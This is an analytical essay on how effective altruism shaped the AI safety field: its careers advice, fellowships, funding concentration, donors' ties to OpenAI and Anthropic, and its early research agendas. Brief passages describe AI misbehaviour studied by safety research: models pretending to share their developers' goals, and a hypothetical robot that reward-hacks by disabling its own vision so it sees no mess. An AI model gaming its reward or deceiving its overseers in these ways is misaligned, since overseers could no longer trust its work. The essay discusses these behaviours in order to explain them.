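80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also published a lot on other causes. In the spring of 2025 it shifted its focus further towards AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that few people were working on the risks, and that time was limited before laws and norms became fixed. The organisation would keep its old articles online, but it told readers not to expect new ones on subjects unrelated to AGI. Its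 job board would still list other kinds of work, with a higher bar for inclusion. For careers outside AI, it pointed people to organisations such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

In early 2026 the organisation changed the announcement's wording on AGI from "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, although it gave neither period a probability above 50%. The strategy stayed the same, and in a May 2026 statement 80,000 Hours (2026) still described the dangers of advanced AI as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

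Some effective altruists disliked how 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI. *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a forum post from March 2025, complained that the organisation had not consulted publicly and said this was inconsistent with EA's emphasis on openness. Another critic argued that comparing causes had always been the core of effective altruism, and that 80,000 Hours was now treating the comparison as finished. Arden Koehler replied for the organisation that people trying to do good always have to choose some intermediate outcome to aim for.

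Koehler is right about organisations in general, since a malaria charity doesn't reopen the case for working on malaria every year. But 80,000 Hours is also one of the main ways into effective altruism. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents named it as important for getting involved. A student who arrives there unsure how to do good will now find far more new material about AI than about other causes. The organisation does say that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

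### From a grant or fellowship to a job

Newcomers who want to do research need a supervisor and time to learn, and small grants pay for the time. Marius was studying for a PhD in machine learning when the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaking fund, paid him to do AI safety research on the side in 2022. He then paused the PhD to join MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. There he concluded that the biggest danger was a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and that nobody was testing for this. He started Apollo to develop such tests.

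Full-time students at Stanford started MATS. Ryan Kidd now runs it with Christian Smith. Kidd had organised an EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics PhD, taken the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and failed to get into two research organisations. He then joined the MATS pilot, sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and was invited to help run it. In January 2026, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, introduced MATS as the world's largest source of new AI safety researchers.

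MATS has accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, according to Kidd, and many of those it turned down were already skilled researchers or engineers. It therefore concentrates more on helping committed people progress faster than on converting sceptics. Kidd attributes this to the long time it takes to produce a researcher and the shortage of good mentors. Other routes include SPAR, which arranges remote research with a mentor; the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley; and policy fellowships for people who would rather work in government.

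The shortage of mentors complicates the multiplier argument. Persuading a talented friend to apply adds less if the friend takes a place that an equally good applicant would have filled, and more if the friend can supervise others or start an organisation. Asya thinks the field badly needs founders. Marius and Kidd both helped create places for other people, but few applicants will do that.

### What the surveys can show

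The best evidence about AI safety specifically comes from two surveys, in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy asked a few hundred people each time what had influenced their careers. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and included employees of AI companies as well as students and other people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked for the four most important influences, and some people named a partner or their own curiosity.

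In 2023, 60 per cent named at least one organisation or programme that the capacity-building team funded. These were some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global or EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
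| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

MATS and the online course were still new, so their low numbers are weak evidence about their influence today. The results for university groups are more impressive, since a quarter of respondents mentioned one unprompted. Asya concludes that fairly simple interventions reliably change careers.

The survey supports a weaker claim. Suppose 1,000 students join reading groups and 50 of them eventually work in AI safety, including 30 who would have found the field anyway. If a funder later surveys those 50, perhaps 40 will sincerely name the group as a major influence, although only 20 would not have entered the field without it. The survey would miss the other 950, some of whom lost interest and some of whom the group may have put off the subject for good.

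People are also bad at knowing what they would have done otherwise. One of Asya's colleagues guessed that they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but said that a career grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. Speeding up a career benefits the field, but less than adding a whole one. Many respondents also knew that the organisation asking the questions had paid for the programmes they were praising.

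A better test would compare people who narrowly won a place on a programme with people who narrowly missed one, and check where both groups were working a few years later. MATS turns away enough capable applicants to make this feasible. Comparing everyone it accepts with everyone it rejects would be misleading, because selectors try to choose the people most likely to succeed. It is reasonable to believe that EA groups and advisers brought a substantial number of people into AI safety, but without such a comparison any precise figure would be a guess.

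### How many people work in the field

The most widely used estimate of the field's size comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which put the total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. For 2022, he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

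McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many staff each had. For groups with broad interests, he guessed what fraction worked on AI safety. His totals differ slightly between the text and the tables, but the larger uncertainty is who belongs on the list.

McAleese's estimate covers staff at organisations he identified as doing AI safety work, so it leaves out academics who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought this made the total much too low. He also pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing and that his own centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese had listed. McAleese also overcounted in places. He gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 staff, but someone who works there suggested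 that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

The non-technical list includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for studying AI's present effects on society. Governments and companies were also hiring, so the growth from 400 to 1,100 AI safety workers doesn't measure how many people effective altruism recruited.

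By the autumn of 2026 the estimate was a year old. McAleese's fitted growth rates were 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for non-technical staff. Extrapolating at those rates gives a field of nearly 1,400 full-time equivalents by that autumn.

### Pressure on students

Organisers want recruits to reach their own conclusions, but they also want more people working on AI safety. These aims can conflict, particularly when the recruits are teenagers. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the University of Toronto's EA group, told the University of Pennsylvania's student magazine, 34th Street, for its feature *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, that CEA had given her club grant money and mentors she found "proselytize-y". The group's stated purpose was to introduce ideas, but she felt it was hard to do that without also telling members to choose careers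 that fitted them. She quit because she disliked feeling like an instrument.

Programmes for school pupils raise the same concern more sharply. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund funded it. Evan Osgood, who attended a 12-day session in Berkeley, came away convinced that AI alignment was a serious problem. He was told there that the world had around 100 AI safety researchers, a third of McAleese's estimate for technical staff in 2022. Understating the number of researchers makes the case for joining look stronger.

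Samuel Ratnam attended both Atlas and Non-Trivial, another programme for school pupils. He said that Non-Trivial's worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that when he returned as a facilitator he tried to win over other students. He does not seem to regret it, and now does alignment research and lives in a shared house with other people in AI safety.

Another Atlas fellow had a much worse experience. The magazine gave her the pseudonym Alice because she fears retaliation for criticising the movement. On the last night, she said, an instructor took her away from the party to argue that biological differences might explain why men were more successful in EA circles. He set a timer and told her she could rejoin the others when it went off. By then she was crying. Two other men had challenged her views during the programme, and afterwards she limited her contact with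 the community.

Brian Berkey, a Penn professor who writes about effective altruism, told the magazine that every social movement has some people who behave badly, but acknowledged that EA had often failed to condemn such behaviour. That answer is too general to address Alice's complaint. An adult with authority over her had presented a private argument about her sex as a test of her rationality, and she felt that showing emotion in that community would count against her.

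CEA's published growth principles put impact ahead of numerical targets, and CEA says it holds back programmes that aren't ready to expand. In 2025 it deprioritised marketing for its opportunities board for that reason. This restraint is useful, but it mainly protects programme quality. Someone like Lin could still feel pressure to recruit even in a small, well-run club.

By 2024 the organisers of the club at Penn had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety", and the club had to start again almost from nothing. Hazem Hassan, an engineering student who had discovered effective altruism at school in Egypt, joined its online chat when he arrived and found nobody there. He looked for co-organisers and advice on the EA Forum, where one commenter praised student groups as a way to produce "value-aligned, high-agency kids" for the movement.

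At the revived group's first general meeting, he began by talking about charity. He told the students that training a guide dog cost about $40,000 in 2013, while surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, cost less than $20. The same money could therefore save 2,000 people from blindness.

Hassan himself is thinking of switching to AI safety. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and give away his income, but a 2025 forecasting study shook him. According to the magazine, even sceptical forecasters saw a 7.6 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would either kill more than half of humanity or push average global happiness below four out of ten. Hassan compares this to a game in which someone guesses a number from one to 13 and half of everybody dies if the guess is right. His comparison makes the forecast sound deadlier than it was, because it leaves out the second outcome, in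 which people could be miserable but alive.

He is open about wanting to recruit. He says leading a club multiplies his impact because he can persuade others to donate or work on AI safety, as well as doing so himself. He also hopes members will have fun. But he told the magazine that many people in the movement have mental health problems because they believe the world may end within ten years and nobody around them agrees. His own worry about AI has made him less excited about the far future.

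## Who paid for the field, and the donors' ties to AI companies

The AI safety field had very little money at first. In 2014 it spent about $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme, but together they spent only about $6.6 million.

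The early donors were mostly rich individuals from the technology world. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and Peter Thiel seems to have made his last donation that year. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, several gifts MIRI received in 2017 came from people who had just become rich through cryptocurrency.

### The main funds

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, soon became the largest donor. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, counted about $336 million in AI safety grants, or roughly 12 per cent of Open Philanthropy's total giving. The median grant was $257,000, but a few very large grants raised the average to $1.67 million.

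Jaan Tallinn has been the main alternative to Open Philanthropy. He pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 and had given about $53 million to AI safety by the same count. The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, and is only partly independent of Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40 per cent of its money in 2022. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and gave AI safety projects about $32 million by August.

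### How much came from one donor

Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety spending in 2017 depends almost entirely on whether one grant counts as safety money. That February, AI Impacts forecast $10.5 million in spending across the field. A month later Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $10 million a year to OpenAI, which at the time spent most of its effort on ordinary AI research. Counting the whole grant raises the total to $20.5 million and makes Open Philanthropy's share about half, before adding its other grants. Without it, the share is much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $1.25 million a year, about 12 per cent of the forecast.

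Better figures exist for 2023, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety, SFF $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4.3 million. The table lists those three first, then other kinds of spending, using estimates from the funding overview.

| What the total includes, 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three charitable funds | $80 million | 57% |
| Plus safety teams at four AI companies | $112 million | 41% |
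| Plus academic research | $123 million | 37% |
| Plus the British government's new AI taskforce | about $250 million | about 19% |

The company figure of $32 million is a guess based on team sizes and salaries, with a stated range of $19 million to $54 million. Across that range, the share in the second row would be between 34 and 46 per cent. The last row is an even more generous estimate, because it treats the whole £100 million that Britain announced in April 2023 as if the taskforce had spent it that year.

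By 2025 the largest donor had increased its lead. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million that year. That was nearly three quarters of the roughly $550 million given by all the funders on the list. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has a lower figure of $351 million, which would make its share 70 per cent. Both calculations leave out the Future of Life Institute, which received a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million in 2021.

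There is no comparable estimate of company and government budgets for 2025. Companies and governments would have needed to spend about $250 million to bring Coefficient's share down to half, enough for roughly 420 staff at the $600,000 each that the overview assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic. They may well have spent that much. But a safety team inside OpenAI cannot easily criticise OpenAI in public, and the 70 per cent figure is the important one for the groups that can, because they rely mostly on donations.

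### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Recipients also had to return many of the donations they had received after 11 August, and Effective Ventures later agreed to pay back about $27 million, the total its charities had received from FTX that year.

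The loss was large for a field of this size. If the Future Fund had kept up its pace from the spring and summer of 2022 for a full year, it would have given AI safety more than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $250,000 for a survey that asked experts when AI would outperform people.

Other donors replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it reassessed, then invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding. More than half of SFF's $53 million in AI safety grants came in 2023. AI Impacts, the group behind the expert survey, got $341,000 from SFF that year. The timing is consistent with Tallinn replacing lost FTX money, although he might have increased his giving anyway.

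Other funders later ran smaller versions of some Future Fund projects. The Future Fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its view of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes. The Future Fund had also given individuals budgets to hand out as they saw fit. Manifund, a funding platform founded in 2023, now does something similar, but it distributed only about $6 million in 2025.

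The number of projects that ended is hard to estimate because there are few records of people who never received a promised grant. The field survived, but with fewer independent sources of money. About 95 per cent of the $80 million from the three charitable funds in 2023 came through Open Philanthropy and SFF, and so largely from two technology fortunes.

### A board seat at OpenAI

OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant of $30 million over three years, with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money would fund.

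Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived soon, an organisation at the frontier of research would have far more influence than one that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two best candidates. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and press for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the grant page that Karnofsky had personal ties to Dario Amodei. Amodei then worked at OpenAI and, like his colleague Paul Christiano, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Readers could see the conflict of interest, but the advice still came from people with a personal stake in the decision.

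Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yet he thought the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, and concluded that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled instead that Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, was relaxed about the offer and would have been happy to go ahead without it, and that Karnofsky used the seat to get other leaders to spend time on safety. Both accounts imply that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, but they provide little evidence that the seat changed what OpenAI did.

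Karnofsky left the board in 2021, but two of its directors in November 2023 also had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then at a Georgetown University think tank that it funded, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. On 17 November they joined Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, in dismissing Altman. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

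Many people saw an effective altruist coup against a chief executive who was moving too fast. The evidence for that is weak. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes, and it was Sutskever who wrote a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about safety or speed had not caused it. (OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary. The summary added that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.)

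Tallinn said at the time that the crisis showed how fragile voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism were. That seems right, because the directors could legally dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff and its main investor. Open Philanthropy's 2017 plan had depended on a board seat carrying more power than that.

### Early money for Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, worth $124 million. The other investors included Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic that also makes AI safety grants. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's companies put in about $500 million of a $580 million round. People and organisations with links to effective altruism supplied most of Anthropic's first $700 million. After FTX collapsed,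 its administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

Moskovitz also had ties to OpenAI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016, and that D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, was on Anthropic's board, although Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

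Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would go to philanthropy. He and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL that does not name the nonprofit. Other charities have begun to share in this kind of wealth, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced one such promise. These arrangements address the suspicion that the donors want to get richer, but a charity that holds shares in an AI company still has more to give when the company does well.

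### Did the money speed up the race?

Critics, some of them effective altruists, argue that all of this helped to create the danger it was supposed to reduce. Open Philanthropy lent OpenAI credibility among people who worried about AI, and career advisers sent talented recruits to the leading companies. Safety research also had commercial uses. OpenAI researchers developed a way to train models on people's judgements of their answers, which the funding overview lists as a contribution to safety. The same technique helped make ChatGPT popular with millions of people. The network also funded Anthropic, which gave OpenAI a strong competitor.

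Karnofsky has accepted part of this, agreeing in a later interview that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. Defenders reply that the companies would have raised money elsewhere. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by late 2023, over 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. Defenders also argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI, and that it is better to have cautious people at the frontier, where they can do research on the newest models and set an example for competitors.

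The point about money is convincing for OpenAI, though it doesn't address the endorsement or the recruits. It is weaker for Anthropic. Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic only after it had become successful. In 2021 and 2022 it was a new company with no product on sale, and it relied on investors who already knew its founders or shared their concerns. Without those early investors it would probably have found other money, but perhaps less of it and later. It is harder to judge whether a smaller Anthropic would have slowed the race, since OpenAI and Google were competing anyway.

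Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, now also pays people to campaign for restrictions that would bind the company. SFF's list of his priorities includes speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches.

### Donors nobody elected

Another objection to large donors would apply even if every grant had worked. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of private power over public matters. The public can't remove a donor the way voters can remove a government or customers can abandon a company, yet it often pays part of the cost of donations through tax breaks. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, argued in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can help people and still undermine their standing as equals if it gives the donor a lasting say over matters they ought to decide together.

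The OpenAI grant illustrates her worry, because Open Philanthropy valued the influence that came with the grant more than anything the money would fund. If transformative AI affects everyone, as it believed, Open Philanthropy was seeking influence over a decision that concerned everyone.

Reich also defends foundations, arguing that they can fund risky, long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid, and that the public can later decide which ones to adopt. AI safety fitted that description well in 2016, but it fits less well now that legislatures are writing AI laws and the same donors pay for some of the experts who advise those legislatures.

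Coefficient Giving acknowledged that its dominance is a problem in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which described its "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also admitted that it had been slow to expand technical safety grants as AI improved. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, declines some grants that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may not be a good fit for the foundation. Coefficient tells new donors that it can typically find them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the next grant Good Ventures would make.

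Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that donors other than Good Ventures gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, across all its causes. Having more donors would reduce the harm from one donor's mistakes, but it would not give the public more control, which is what Reich and Saunders-Hastings are asking for. Coefficient has meanwhile sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

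### The next wave

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient still gives more to global health. Reid (2026) put its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

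Even so, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding may be falling. The funder bulletin's forecasts for 2026 total roughly $1.8 billion, of which Coefficient would supply about 56 per cent. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, might direct $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, might direct $250 million. Funders whose main backers own or have owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, including Coefficient, SFF and Macroscopic, would supply more than three quarters of the total.

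Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could increase that proportion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company matches employees' gifts of shares. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. It says that about a fifth of its stock, including earlier pledges, will go to public benefit. Anthropic had not explained who would govern the fund when the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported the plan.

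None of this money has been paid out yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders can revoke their pledges. Within days of the flotation, the company's value had also fallen from $1.5 trillion to a little over $1 trillion, and at that price the founders' pledges are worth closer to $80 billion.

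Even a small part of the money would transform the field. A tenth of the original $112 billion, spent on AI safety over ten years, would be about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient spends now. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that donors from the AI companies will overwhelm a narrow set of advocacy groups. The money could also compromise the organisations that check Anthropic's work. Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for potential outside reviewers.

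For its March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*, Transformer asked several of these organisations what donations they would accept. Transformer covers AI, and Coefficient is its main funder. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives and has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from the companies' employees.

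## Which research questions the early field chose, and which it left out

Donors can only fund research that somebody has proposed, and in 2014 few people had a list of technical problems to offer. MIRI wrote one of the first detailed lists. Over the next four years, researchers with ties to effective altruism helped write several more. Computer scientists with no connection to the movement already knew about some of the problems on these lists.

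### Mathematics for an idealised agent

In December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's programme in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Nobody knew how engineers would build a superintelligent machine, so the two looked for theory that would apply to any design. One problem was logical uncertainty, or how to judge how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has had time to prove it. Another was how a machine that improves itself could rely on a more capable successor whose decisions it could not predict. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, including one on corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or switch it off.

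MIRI is older than effective altruism, so the movement can't take credit for these questions, but effective altruists would have recognised the reasons for choosing them. One heading near the end of the agenda was "Topics that are Tractable, Uncrowded, and Focused". This is close to the movement's own tests of solvability and neglectedness, though the resemblance doesn't show who borrowed from whom. The EA Forum post *miri posts its technical research agenda link* recommended that part of the paper to effective altruists.

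In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced a second agenda that would take about half of its research time. It covered eight areas of research on systems that learn from data, the kind companies were building. MIRI retitled the older agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish the two. Taylor and her co-authors (2016) acknowledged that many of the eight areas already interested other machine-learning researchers, so by MIRI's own test of crowding, the second agenda had a weaker claim to special support. Philosophers had worked on decision theory for decades, but it is hard to see who besides MIRI would have turned the first agenda's problems into a research programme on superintelligence.

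### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came out a month before MIRI's second agenda and took a more practical approach. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They focused on accidents, in which designers have one aim in mind but the system they build does something harmful instead. They thought researchers could discuss accidents without mentioning superintelligence, and that mentioning it tended to make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their main example was an office-cleaning robot.

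| Problem | What the robot might do | Earlier research, by the authors' account |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | Little |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it detects no mess | Little |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking what belongs to whom | Fairly little |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | A lot |
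| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor | A lot |

Side effects are hard to prevent. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Penalising any change to the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing things. A better rule might compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers limiting the robot's empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

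Machine-learning researchers were already studying safe exploration and distributional shift, and would almost certainly have continued without outside influence. The case for such influence is stronger for side effects and reward hacking. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat *Concrete Problems* as the paper that turned the worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into technical work. MIRI noted "a fair bit of overlap" between *Concrete Problems* and its own agendas. Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy by 2017, but the authors worked at companies and universities and did not depend on effective altruist donors to write the paper.

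### Learning what people want

If designers can't write down a safe goal, a machine might learn one from people. Amodei and colleagues discussed one such approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goals, which the machine has to infer. Stuart Russell, whose support for Bostrom's argument had impressed Karnofsky, helped develop it at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

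Another approach is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which behaviour people will approve of. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reduced the problem to one question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" This research agenda, written mostly by researchers at DeepMind, built on the work of MIRI, Amodei and Christiano. It described the problems it highlighted as "tractable and neglected", terms that effective altruists use to choose causes.

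The question of how to make an AI system do what its user intends leaves out the other people it affects. A landlord who uses software to screen tenants may get exactly what he intends, while the tenants have good reason to object. The question also had obvious commercial value, since companies want products that do what customers ask. They would probably have developed something similar to training on human feedback without effective altruism, although perhaps later. The method is attractive for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

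### Looking inside models

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model reaches its answers. The best evidence about what would have happened without the safety community comes from *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the subject by two researchers from the older language-processing tradition. Chris Olah, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" at OpenAI in 2020. He used it to distinguish efforts to find the computations inside a network from the popular practice of highlighting which pixels in an image had influenced the result.

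This was new in image recognition. In 2021, Olah and several colleagues who had moved to Anthropic turned to language models. Other researchers had been studying the inner workings of these models since at least 2016 and had founded their own workshop in 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often reinvented existing methods, and popular tutorials still began their history of the field in 2021 or 2022.

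*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes the complaint that mechanistic researchers were "rediscovering" old techniques, and their reply that more detailed explanations gave deeper insight. The reply has some merit. A language model that sees the sequence A B A B A can predict that B comes next. The Anthropic team traced this to an interaction between parts of the network that find an earlier A and parts that pick out what followed it. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining this interaction went beyond earlier work.

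Interpretability research would have existed without effective altruism. The safety community added more people, more money and a further reason to do it, the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour that tests might miss. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that funding and status now encourage researchers from the older tradition to call their work mechanistic too.

### Governing advanced AI

The political scientist Allan Dafoe led a group at the Future of Humanity Institute that became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), he asked how the world should manage the transition to advanced AI. He divided the subject into the technical possibilities, the politics among companies, governments and the public, and the institutions that people would ideally want.

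GovAI had closer ties to effective altruism than most of the technical groups. Dafoe presented his ideas at an EA Global conference in 2017. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he said that almost a dozen people were working with him. In its 2018 annual report, GovAI thanked Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute for funding. It also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a general British research charity, so the subject could attract money from outside effective altruism. Political scientists and lawyers would surely have studied AI anyway, but they seem less likely to have organised a field so early around machines that did not yet exist.

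### Why ethics stayed outside

Researchers who chose these subjects did not necessarily think discrimination was trivial. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but they focused on accidents. For donors who followed the effective altruist framework, scale explains the choice better than neglectedness does. AI ethics was also a small field, and its two main conferences began only in 2018. But a biased hiring tool will rank low next to extinction even if few people study it.

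Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, show how research topics later divided between AI ethics and AI safety. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Only the ethics papers gave much attention to software that manages workers, data collected without consent, or the lack of any way to challenge an automated decision. Self-improving machines and agents that collude with each other appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

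Both sets of papers also covered seven of the same kinds of risk, including unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour. Safety papers had become more similar to ethics papers over time, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. The comparison is slanted because many of the safety papers came from a list of organisations that included MIRI, GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It covers what those institutions and a few dozen others studied, but omits the blog posts where safety researchers did much of their early thinking.

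### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. They classified a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers.

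The study's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here that means the share of collaborations in which both authors belong to the same camp, which was 83.1 per cent. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had paired up at random, the share would have been about half.

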